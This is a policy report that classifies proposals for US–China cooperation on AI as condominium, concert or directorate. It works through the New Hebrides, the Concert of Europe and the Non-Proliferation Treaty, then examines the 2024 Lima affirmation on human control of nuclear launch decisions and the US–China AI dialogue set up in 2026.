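# US–China AI cooperation proposals classified as condominium, concert or directorate

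## What are condominium, concert and directorate, and how can a text be matched to one?

Proposals for US–China cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI) are plans for the two countries to jointly manage some part of the most advanced AI. Governments, scientists, think tanks and forecasters have published many. They range from modest ones, such as an emergency hotline, to ambitious ones, such as a laboratory run jointly by the two governments. Few specify what kind of political arrangement they would create, though this matters a good deal, especially to the countries that would have no say in it.

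Condominium, concert and directorate are old terms in international relations for forms of co-management, in which two or more powers jointly make decisions that each could otherwise make alone or that bind others. In a condominium, two powers jointly control a shared object or settle matters for others, and each can block the other. In a concert, great powers that recognise one another consult regularly and accommodate some of each other's interests while they continue to compete. In a directorate, an inner group of leading states steers a wider body whose other members have lesser rights. In parallel restraint, each state limits itself at home and may tell the other about it, but they decide nothing jointly, so it is not co-management.

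The model for a condominium is a Pacific archipelago, for a concert the Europe of 1815, and for a directorate the United Nations. A text about AI will never match any of these cases exactly, so it helps to know the defining features of each.

### Condominium

The word "condominium" has a narrow meaning in law. Samuels (2008), in *Condominium Arrangements in International Practice*, defines it as the joint sovereignty of two or more states over a territory. The name is Latin for joint lordship, and the idea comes from Roman rules about property that several owners hold undivided. Each state accepts that the whole territory belongs to it jointly with the others, rather than taking a separate part.

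Samuels's best colonial example is the New Hebrides, now Vanuatu. British and French settlers quarrelled over land there, and neither government had jurisdiction over the islanders. Delegates drew up terms in London in February 1906. The convention of 20 October 1906 set up the condominium, which lasted until the islands' independence in 1980. Under the text in the Pacific Islands Treaty Series (1906), the group became a "region of joint influence" in which each power kept jurisdiction over its own citizens and neither could exercise separate control over the islands.

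Each government appointed a High Commissioner, who delegated powers to a Resident Commissioner in the territory. Samuels reports that the two Residents acted together on all major decisions. The decision rule, meaning the rule by which a body reaches a binding choice, was unanimity of two, which gave each Resident a veto. The police had two divisions of equal strength, one under each Resident, but the two sides had to direct them jointly when using them for the purposes of the convention. Local taxes needed the agreement of both High Commissioners. If the joint budget fell short, each government paid half of the gap. A naval commission with officers from both countries could help keep order, but except in urgent cases it acted only at the request of both High Commissioners.

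The articles on police, common services and taxes name nobody to break a deadlock between Britain and France, but the article on the Joint Court does. Each government appointed one judge, and together they invited the King of Spain to appoint the third, who presided and could be neither British nor French. If only one government complained about the president, the King decided whether he stayed. Anyone who designs a two-power body faces the same choice between accepting deadlock and bringing in an outsider. Samuels says a territory needs some final authority, which the partners can supply themselves through a governor they select or an independent tribunal. In the New Hebrides, the post of court president lapsed in 1939, according to *A Political Memoir of the Anglo-French Condominium of the New Hebrides* (Woodward, 2014), the recollections of a British official who arrived there in 1953.

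Much of the daily government was not joint. Duncan Sandys, Britain's colonial secretary, told Parliament in 1963 that the two Residents were jointly responsible for governing the condominium and separately responsible for purely British or purely French concerns (Hansard, *British and French Commissioners*). Until 1978, according to the brief *New Hebrides Condominium*, each national administration ran its own schools, police, co-operatives and medical services, while the two Residents together ran public health, posts and telecommunications. Shared sovereignty therefore did not require a shared staff, but it did make both sides very careful about parity. Under 1957 rules preserved by PacLII, an archive of Pacific law, the Residents took turns presiding over the islands' Advisory Council unless they agreed otherwise. There was also a gentleman's agreement that the two flags would fly at equal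 height. Woodward, then a junior officer who had never heard of it, remembers telling a French official, probably in 1954, that the British wouldn't mind if the French flag flew from higher ground than theirs.

People living under the arrangement had no such parity. The convention barred islanders from becoming subjects or citizens of either power. The High Commissioners had authority over the islanders' chiefs and could jointly make regulations that bound the islanders. The preamble to a later regulation, in ODSAS's *Règlementation Conjointe des Nouvelles-Hébrides*, traces this power to the convention. Citizens of other countries had the same rights as the British and French, but they had to choose one of the two legal systems within six months, or the authorities chose for them. Their governments had no say, and Britain and France set up the arrangement partly to keep such governments out.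 In the 1907 instructions to the High Commissioners, which Samuels quotes, the two countries assume jurisdiction jointly and so "provide against the possible appearance of a third Power".

Lawyers have mostly thought condominium a poor idea. Hersch Lauterpacht, a leading international lawyer of the last century, saw nothing in legal theory to prevent a permanent one. But he doubted it would work in practice, because only states on good terms could run a territory together, and they would find a simpler arrangement. Samuels answers that the old condominia failed largely because governments thought of sovereignty as indivisible, and that the European Union shows how far they have since abandoned that view. The EU is a weak example for rivals, however, because its members are close partners, as Lauterpacht thought they would have to be. Samuels also finds that condominia over a common frontier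 have generally been shorter-lived than those over distant colonies, where the partners had no shared border to cause trouble. The United States shared two Pacific atolls, Canton and Enderbury, with Britain from 1939 to 1979. Their agreement left each side's claim intact and provided for one official from each government, but it let an American company build the airport, which shows that partners with equal title can make unequal use of a territory.

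Commentators have also applied the word beyond territory. In the Cold War, a "condominium" of the United States and the Soviet Union meant the two powers settling matters without consulting everyone else. Bull (1963), in *Bombs and Balances*, described why this worried people. Washington and Moscow had just agreed to a limited ban on nuclear tests. Bull accepted that tension between them had eased, but he thought this had worsened each one's relations with some of its allies, and he wondered whether the antagonism had shrunk or only moved elsewhere. Carsten Holbraad's volume *Super powers and world order* (1971) started from limited co-operation between the superpowers and considered whether anarchy or a more stable order would follow.

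The legal and political senses of "condominium" both centre on joint decisions that either partner can block. The New Hebrides illustrates both senses, because Britain and France shared the territory and ruled its people without consulting them.

### Concert

The Concert of Europe was the practice of consultation among the great powers after the defeat of Napoleon. Austria, Britain, Prussia and Russia, which had fought France as allies, pledged to uphold the Vienna peace settlement of 1815 and to meet when something threatened it. France soon joined them. After 1822 they met less regularly, holding summits and conferences of ambassadors as needed. Historians widely agree that a concert existed from 1815 to 1848 but disagree about whether it lasted until 1914.

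*Concerts as a mode of ordering in world politics* (Humphreys, 2017) starts from the problem that the concert model has only one undisputed example, from the nineteenth century. A definition that follows this example too closely rules out every later case. Robert Jervis, for instance, held that concerts arise only after a major war against a state that might have dominated the rest, so by that definition the US and China cannot form one today, whatever they sign. Humphreys instead uses Max Weber's notion of an ideal type, a concept that spells out the logic of an idea and that no real case matches completely. The analyst then asks how closely a given case matches it.

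His ideal-typical concert is an institution that provides order under anarchy, which in this field means only that no government stands above the states. It centres on great powers that recognise each other's status. It aims to make war among them rarer and less severe by accommodating competing interests, and it leaves them free to compete.

The ideal type of a concert has no required procedures. Members must consult often enough to reach common understandings, but they can do so by summit, committee or letter, because Humphreys distinguishes a concert more by the ends of consultation than by its form. A plan for regular meetings is therefore a plan for a concert only if the meetings serve some accommodation, in which each side gives ground on interests it can spare and accepts that some of the other's are legitimate. To do this, governments must be able to rank their own interests and keep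 a dispute on one issue from spreading to others.

Humphreys also distinguishes concerts from similar arrangements. Unlike an alliance, a concert has no fixed enemy. War among its members remains conceivable, unlike in a security community, whose members have stopped expecting to fight each other. No single state dominates a concert, and it deals only with security, which is why he is inclined to call the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, a club rather than a concert.

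The historical Concert of Europe differed from the type in several ways. Its members were far from equal. The historian Paul Schroeder, whom Humphreys cites, counted two superpowers (Russia and Britain), one genuine but vulnerable great power (France), a weaker one (Austria), and Prussia, which was called a great power only by courtesy. The members kept European questions separate from colonial and naval ones, so that a dispute overseas would not necessarily wreck an understanding in Europe. They accepted one another's local spheres of influence, and before a summit they wrote to each other at length to find out which issues mattered most to whom. These practices show how the powers accommodated one another in the nineteenth century, but they are not part of the definition, and a modern concert might use other means.

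### Directorate

A directorate requires a larger organisation whose rules give its leading states more power than the other members. In 1958, Charles de Gaulle proposed that the United States, Britain and France jointly steer Western strategy, an arrangement people soon called a directorate for NATO. The United Nations Security Council is another example, set out in writing and still operating.

The UN Charter gives the Security Council fifteen members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have permanent seats, and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. A decision on any non-procedural matter needs nine votes and fails if any of the five permanent members votes against it. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, and under Article 25 all UN members, including the great majority without a seat, agree to carry out its decisions. An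 amendment to the Charter takes effect only if all five permanent members ratify it, so each can block changes to its own position.

Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can block the others, just as each Resident could in the New Hebrides. But the five cannot act alone, because a decision needs nine votes and so at least four elected members must agree. Those members also speak and propose their own texts. A state under a directorate therefore has a smaller role in decisions, whereas an islander under the condominium had none. This difference does not settle whether either arrangement is legitimate.

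### Where the words overlap

Scholars do not consistently distinguish these terms. Bull's standard work on order among states, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), puts two of them under a single heading, "A Great Power Concert or Condominium". This is the last of six roles it lists for great powers, after preserving the general balance of power, controlling crises, limiting war, local preponderance and spheres of influence. An essay on E-International Relations explains that Bull distinguishes between great powers managing their relations with one another and exploiting their preponderance over the rest, alone or in concert. The list most naturally reads as placing concert in the second category, whereas Humphreys's concert is mainly a way for great powers to avoid fighting each other.

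The label given to an arrangement does little to show which type it is. Humphreys lists the thaw between Washington and Moscow in the early 1970s among the periods that scholars have called a "concert", while contemporaries who disliked it called it a condominium. Counting the members does not distinguish the two types either, because Humphreys requires only that the members of a concert be "at least two in number".

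This report therefore distinguishes a two-power concert from a condominium by what the two powers decide about. In a concert they regulate how they treat each other, while in a condominium they jointly decide over a shared object or over others. This keeps Bull's distinction between managing relations and exploiting preponderance, but places "concert" under the first instead of the second, which is closer to Humphreys. A treaty in which two rivals cap their own weapons and meet regularly to discuss compliance is a concert. If the same rivals decide which other countries may have such weapons, that is a condominium.

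The historical Concert of Europe also acted as a directorate, making decisions about other states. In 1830 and 1831, representatives of the five powers met in London and decided that Belgium should be independent and neutral, over the protests of the Dutch king who had ruled it. The Vienna settlement also left behind a condominium in the strict legal sense. Its final act failed to assign the small district of Moresnet, as Samuels recounts, so the Netherlands and Prussia shared it from 1816. Belgium later replaced the Netherlands, and the arrangement lasted until 1919. Since a single settlement can contain more than one model, it is sensible to classify a text's clauses one by one rather than force a single label on the whole.

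A condominium and a directorate can both bind other states, but they differ in membership. If the other states belong to the body and have some rights in it, however small, the leading states form a directorate. If the two states decide and the others only receive the result, the arrangement is a condominium. Two states can also form a directorate, provided that they lead a larger body.

### The four questions

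Few official texts will announce which model they follow. Bull's explanation, quoted in Wilson's (1999) review of *The Anarchical Society*, is that great powers "cannot formalize and make explicit the full extent of their special position", because other states reject a formal hierarchy and would resent the claim. A document can call itself a partnership, a dialogue or a framework and still contain a veto over the rest of the world. Its label is therefore little help in classifying it, and the reader has to answer four questions from its clauses.

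**What does the arrangement govern?** The classification depends mostly on this answer. The arrangement may govern a thing, such as a laboratory or a stock of computer chips; how two states behave towards each other; or what other states and their companies are allowed to do.

**Who decides, and by what rule?** Possible rules include unanimity, weighted voting and consultation, after which each party decides for itself. Phrases such as "work together on" or "coordinate" don't specify a rule, so they could describe either a joint board or an informal annual meeting.

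**How do the parties enforce it?** Verification and enforcement are often confused. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Enforcement, in the strict sense, is what happens when the check finds a breach. A text can provide for thorough inspections without consequences, or the reverse.

**What standing do third states have?** Third states are all states other than the United States and China. A proposal may give them a vote, a seat without a vote, an invitation to sign later, or only duties, or it may not mention them.

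The typical answers differ by model.

| | Condominium | Concert | Directorate | No co-management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it governs | A shared object, or the affairs of others | How the members treat each other | The affairs of a wider body | Each state's own conduct |
| Who decides | Two powers, each with a veto | The members, by consultation and mutual accommodation | An inner group with special rights, inside a larger membership | Each state alone |
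| Enforcement | The two powers, jointly or through a joint organ | Diplomatic pressure among the members | Organs that the inner group can direct or block | None, or each side's own threats |
| Third states | Outside, and subject to the result | Outside, and affected indirectly | Inside, with lesser rights | No role |

The last column is there because much of what people call cooperation involves no joint decision. Notification is the clearest example. If one government tells the other about an accident, both may be safer, yet each remains free to respond as it likes. Two states must agree to install a notification line, but the classification depends on whether they decide anything together once it exists. A text that obliges them to consult and seek a common response before either acts has begun to move towards a concert. Parallel restraint also belongs in this column, even where each side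 has the other in mind. So does deterrence, because a state that holds back for fear of reprisal has adjusted to its rival without making a joint decision.

Short statements and opinion pieces leave many of the answers out, and the correct entry for these is "not specified", not a guess at what the authors meant. A proposal for a joint laboratory, for example, is compatible with an equal board, a neutral director or a majority vote among the scientists, so it doesn't establish that each side could veto the laboratory's work. The laboratory is a shared object, which points to a condominium, but without a decision rule the assignment remains provisional. If a text doesn't mention third states, that is not evidence that its authors would exclude them.

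Other texts mix the models, so each clause gets its own label. One document might ask two governments to share warnings (no co-management), hold regular talks on limits to their own military systems (concert) and control the export of dangerous AI models to everyone else (condominium). A single label for the whole document would hide the export clause, which matters most to the rest of the world. Humphreys's warning about ideal types applies throughout, because a clause can only be closer to one model than to another. Two careful readers may label a borderline clause differently, but they should at least be able to point to the words they disagree about.

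### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a worked example

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which states began to sign in July 1968 and which entered into force in 1970, is a good test case because it is hard to fit under a single label. Here the pair is the United States and the Soviet Union, and any other country is a third state.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly governs the conduct of countries other than the five it recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Under Article I, these five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them. Under Article II, all other parties agree not to acquire them. Article I restricts only what the five pass on, not their own arsenals. Article VI does cover those arsenals, committing every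 party to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical target and creates no body to judge progress.

Different countries held the power to decide during the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than in its operation. Washington and Moscow co-chaired the eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva. In August 1967 they submitted separate but identical drafts, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. The text could advance only if both accepted it, and its main effect was to settle what other countries could do. The drafting was therefore a condominium in the political sense, though a diluted one, because other governments could bargain over the text, as the people of the New Hebrides could not in 1906. The governments' bargaining gave the duty to negotiate on disarmament,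 previously only in the preamble, its own article and replaced unlimited duration with an initial term of twenty-five years.

Once in force, the treaty has a different decision rule. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty. This veto is shared more widely than the Security Council's, because Article VIII also gives it to every party on the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. The inner group for amendments is therefore wider than the five nuclear-weapon states. Those states had no special vote on how long the treaty should last. Article X left that to a majority of the parties after twenty-five years, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

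The inequality is plainest in verification. Article III requires the non-nuclear states, but not the nuclear-weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards, which are accounts and inspections that check whether a state is diverting material from peaceful uses to weapons. The treaty itself has no penalties. If the agency's board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, then under the agency's statute the board reports this to the Security Council. The Council's five permanent members are today the same five countries that the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, and each can veto a penalty against itself or a friendly state.

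The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives third states some standing, though a lesser one. No country has to join, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. Members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV, attend the conferences that review the treaty, and can leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

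The joint US–Soviet drafting is a condominium, although other states could amend the result. The division into two classes, the one-sided inspections and the amendment veto are features of a directorate. Article VI is at most an invitation to a concert. It contains no machinery for negotiating missile limits, and the two superpowers later negotiated limits on their missiles in separate talks with their own rules. If one label has to cover the treaty in operation, directorate fits best, because the other states are parties to it but have fewer rights.

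The entry should record a weak directorate. The five hold a privileged status under the treaty and can block changes to it, but this gives them less power than permanent members have in the Security Council. A directorate should also direct, and the five give no orders under the treaty. They have no council of their own in it, and the agency's board, which includes many other countries, runs the inspections.

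The split between drafting and operation matters most for the later sections. Suppose Washington and Beijing wrote rules for advanced AI and then opened them for other states to sign. Judged by its drafting alone, the arrangement would be a condominium, but the finished institution might look like a directorate or even a treaty among equals. Classifying it therefore requires an entry for drafting and another for operation, along with the clause on how far other states could change the text before signing.

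## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear launch decisions in 2024?

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The affirmation is one sentence long and appears only in the readouts, the separate accounts of the meeting that each government released. They published no joint text.

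### Two accounts of one sentence

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The English wording here is identical in the main Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), except that "stressed" replaces "affirmed".

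The change of verb probably comes from translation. In the Chinese-language readout that Han and Yang wrote for Xinhua, the state news agency, a single verb meaning "affirm" or "confirm" introduces the points about AI, and the nuclear clause follows with "should", without a separate verb for "stress". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a second account that a ministry spokesperson published later the same day, uses "affirmed".

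The accounts differ more over the next sentence. In the American version, the leaders also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner". China's main readout omits this sentence in both languages, but the spokesperson's overview lists both sentences among the "common understandings" reached at Lima. China therefore endorsed the sentence on military AI but gave it less prominence.

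It was mostly the American side that called the outcome an "agreement". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the readout would state the point as an agreement, but the word in the readout is only "affirmed". Reuters' headline, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024), mentions AI. The sentence in the readouts doesn't, but its place in the AI paragraph of both readouts gives it that context.

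### What the sentence covers

The Lima affirmation covers only one stage of a nuclear launch, the leader's choice among options. Before that choice, satellites and radars detect something, officers and software judge whether it is an attack, how large it is and where it came from, and planners prepare the options. Afterward, the order goes out to the crews. The equipment and procedures for all these stages are known as nuclear command, control and communications.

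AI could be used at almost every other stage. The NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risk, expects it to speed up early warning and help identify the kind of attack under way. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), a study of the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, found that all of them already use some AI techniques in these systems. It describes today's deep-learning models as a different and much larger challenge.

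None of these uses would conflict with what Biden and Xi affirmed. Suppose a model mistakes faulty sensor data for incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch. A human made the decision, which is consistent with the affirmation, even though the machine's error caused the war. A later UN resolution addresses this sort of case in its warnings about shortened response times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

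The sentence also leaves unclear whether a leader can decide in advance and let a machine carry out the launch. In a crisis, a leader might switch on a system that retaliates automatically if an attack destroys the government. One could argue that the leader made the decision by switching it on, or that no human controls the later launch. The readouts don't settle this, because neither government defined "human control".

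### How the two governments reached it

The United States had already accepted broader wording. In a paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, it joined Britain and France in committing to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes these words as long-standing French and British policy. "Informing" a decision covers early warning and advice, and "executing" covers what follows the order. Each government can judge which actions are "critical", but the commitment still extends well beyond the decision itself, unlike the Lima wording.

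In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms-control official, said that the Biden administration would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia. In a project that the State Department supported, the European Leadership Network, a think tank, proposed that official bilateral talks focus on keeping nuclear systems under human control, while experts outside government worked out practical ways to assure it.

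China was slow to agree. GZERO's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) describes months of reported resistance before Lima. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter recalled that China had refused earlier that autumn to sign a text from a meeting in Seoul that ruled out AI in nuclear launches, and asked what had changed. Sullivan referred him to Beijing and added only that the two sides "did not have this agreement at Woodside", the Californian town where the presidents had met a year before, and had it now. China had never made the statement before, according to an NPR report carried by WUTC (2024).

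The United States may have given up the wording on warning and execution so that China would agree to the narrower statement. This is a guess from the two texts, since neither government has explained the drafting, and summit readouts tend to be brief anyway.

### What followed

When a reporter asked whether the incoming Trump administration had given any assurance that it would carry out the agreement, Sullivan replied, "No, obviously not."

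In October 2025 Mexico introduced a draft resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23, which is not legally binding on states. Its preamble notes the Lima affirmation and urges "other similar explicit declarations". The operative paragraphs go further than the Lima affirmation. They demand human control and oversight of the whole command system, and they urge nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines under which AI will never independently initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons.

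The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singapore research school. None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported the text, although its preamble took note of statements by four of them: China, the United States, France and Britain. The Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, sees the result as a structural divide between countries with nuclear weapons and countries without them. The divide isn't exact, because Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted no, and Japan abstained.

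On the same day, the United States voted against a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. China neither voted against it nor abstained.

The American vote on 80/23 leaves open whether the Trump administration stands by the affirmation made in Lima, because a government can hold that a human must decide on a launch and still object to other states making demands about its early-warning software. The administration did show little enthusiasm for declarations in general. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic and unofficial record, the American delegate told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the obstacle to disarmament was "not a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements" but the failure of China and Russia to engage in meaningful arms control. The dialogue on AI that Washington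 and Beijing announced in September 2026, which the next section covers, would be an obvious place to repeat the affirmation.

Russia is the most important state that the affirmation does not cover, and its objections to the Mexican draft suggest that it would be hard to bring in. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), also an unofficial record, the Russian delegate called the initiative premature because states shared no definition of AI or of human control. He argued that any commitment made without shared definitions would be speculative and open to different interpretations. He also wanted the subject discussed as part of strategic stability as a whole, mainly among nuclear-armed states.

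Russia's point about definitions is fair, whatever its motives, and it applies to the Lima sentence as much as to the resolution. Switzerland voted for the Mexican text but made a related complaint that the text took too little account of what human control requires in the nuclear field.

Australia also supported the resolution and saw more value in it. Its delegate was glad that the text backed the existing commitments of China, France, Britain and the United States, and encouraged Mexico to keep trying to persuade the nuclear powers. Egypt was another supporter, but its delegate regretted that Mexico had given up much of the draft's ambition in search of common ground, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back".

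The Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda for its 2026 session. The three Western powers had made their commitment at the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The next one ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026).

### Parallel restraint or the start of a concert?

The four questions have different answers for different parts of the readouts, so the sentences on AI need separate entries, as do the principles for US–China relations that the presidents reaffirmed at the same meeting.

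| Clause | What it governs | Who decides | Enforcement | Third states | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each state's own launch decisions | Each state alone | None, and no verification | Not mentioned | Parallel restraint |
| Prudent and responsible military AI | Each state's own weapons development | Each state alone | None | Not mentioned | Parallel restraint, very loosely worded |
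| Addressing AI risks and improving safety and international cooperation | Not specified | Not specified | None | Possible partners, with no stated role | Not specified |
| Guiding principles, such as open lines of communication and responsible management of competition | How the two states treat each other | Consultation | None | Covered only by a pledge to uphold the UN Charter | Weak concert |

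The nuclear clause creates no joint body and gives neither government a say in how the other arranges its forces. Each decides for itself what counts as human control and whether it has kept it. Washington and Beijing had to agree on the wording, and either could have refused, but they did not agree to manage anything jointly. The clause doesn't specify whose control over whose weapons is to be maintained, so it could be read as a rule for every nuclear state. Even on that reading, it imposes no duty on other countries. This rules out a condominium, and also a directorate, since there is no wider body for the two to lead.

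The argument for calling the nuclear sentence the first norm of a concert is that the readouts around it contain much of the mutual recognition and consultation that mark a concert. The presidents reaffirmed seven principles, including mutual respect, preventing conflict and "responsibly managing competitive aspects of the relationship". Both sides wanted to keep their channels of communication open, including military ones. Sullivan explained the nuclear sentence in similar terms, saying the long-term danger was that two countries with nuclear weapons and advanced AI might fail to reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

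But Xi was less comfortable with managed rivalry than the shared principles suggest. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that competition between major countries should not be the underlying logic of the times. The nuclear sentence also contains little, if any, of the accommodation that a concert needs. If China did agree in exchange for a narrower text, that was a concession about wording, and both countries could continue everything they were already doing.

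The main objection to the affirmation as policy is that the two leaders ruled out something neither of them meant to do. Sullivan came close to conceding this when he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. The verb "maintain" also implies that human control was already in place. On this view, neither side gave anything up, so the affirmation doesn't show what either would give up when restraint would put it at a disadvantage.

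Sullivan replied that "you need to start somewhere", with basic principles, and build from there. His argument has some merit, because a promise not to automate launches is easiest to make before anyone wants to break it, and the temptation may grow. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* warned that the hope of a strategic edge and the fear of falling behind could push the nuclear powers to race to adopt unproven systems. A Chinese or American official who proposed automatic launch would now have to explain away a statement by his own president. Just over a year after the meeting, the UN General Assembly cited the precedent when it urged similar declarations.

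The reply is weaker on whether the two governments will build on the sentence. When a broader version came to a vote in 2025, one of them voted no and the other abstained. Verification would be the natural next step, but it would be difficult even between friendly states, because each would have to let the other examine the software in its most secret systems. China has shown no interest in that kind of openness. In the 2025 debate on a different resolution, its delegate objected to uniform standards of nuclear transparency and insisted that states take such measures voluntarily, according to their own conditions.

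The sentence on nuclear weapons is therefore parallel restraint, and only the principles around it come closer to a concert. The arrangement would count as a concert if the two governments agreed to consult each other on what human control requires, or to discuss each other's use of AI in early warning before deploying it. Either step would oblige them to take account of each other's fears about a surprise attack, which the Lima text does not require. Russia prefers talks among the nuclear-armed states, which would suggest a larger concert of the same kind, where countries without nuclear weapons, including Mexico, would have little say.

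## What did the two governments set up in 2026, and what were they urged to do with it?

Official US–China talks on AI began under Biden, lapsed after Trump took office, and restarted in 2026. By late November the two governments had created a dialogue and promised to open a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Neither arrangement gives one country a say over the other's AI. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of keeping the most powerful models out of other people's hands. If the two governments did that together, they would be making that decision for the rest of the world.

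### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks took place in Geneva in May 2024. Two published explanations of why they failed give opposite accounts of the American delegation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary, write that the discussion drifted from AI risks into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) says the channel failed mainly because it was staffed by generalists from the diplomatic service and the National Security Council, rather than by institutions that understood the most advanced models and had authority over them.

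The American leaders were Tarun Chhabra, the Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Both worked on technology policy, but neither ran an office that tests AI models, so each description is partly right. A mismatch of delegations can spoil one meeting, but the lack of an institutional home better explains why the talks did not continue after the Biden administration.

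The two governments returned to the subject because of a new model. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown weaknesses in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. According to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, aimed particularly at keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

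Five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue. He said it was meant to ensure that AI serves human progress and the well-being of the international community, a broader purpose than Bessent had described. Beijing presented the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society noted in June that Washington had issued no statement of its own, so the only source for the "protocol" is a television interview.

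### The September summit

Until shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, it was unclear whether officials would discuss AI. They discussed it in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the state news agency's report, says only that the two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

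The White House published a fact sheet on the presidents' own meeting, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to the passage quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" the US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". Super intelligence has been the US government's official term for AI since 2026 and does not imply AI beyond human ability. The next exchange was due by November. The two sides also "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", so the dialogue existed from September but the channel had not yet been set up.

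According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries.

The quoted passage does not mention non-state actors, although Bessent had reportedly raised the goal of keeping powerful models from them as recently as late August. The governments either dropped the idea or left it for later talks.

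### Did the November exchange take place?

Bessent described the dialogue again on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by a Russian state outlet, quotes him as expecting the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep people in charge of the technology. He said the two countries were setting up a direct channel for quick warnings, which suggests that the channel was not yet working.

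A separate "US–China Political Dialogue" met in Beijing two days later. News' *China, US hold political dialogue as Xi set to host Trump* (2026) lists participants from American political parties and business, and from Chinese agencies, think tanks and universities. The head of the Communist Party's international department spoke for the Chinese side.

Trump and Xi then met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Whether this was the promised exchange depends on how one reads the fact sheet. The Korea Times took "the next exchange" to mean the presidents' own meeting, in which case it took place. CBS News described a dialogue specifically on AI, which remains unconfirmed because press reports up to about 22 November mention no separate session of officials and no delegation list. Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did travel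 with Trump.

The two sides described the result in Shenzhen differently. Xi called for more "communication and coordination" against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent was more specific in an interview the next day, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump told reporters the same day, 20 November, that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) adds that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would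 apply.

Bessent's version covers far more than the Lima affirmation, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also less precise, because he did not define "major". Like the Lima text, it leaves unclear how it applies to machines that a person switches on in advance.

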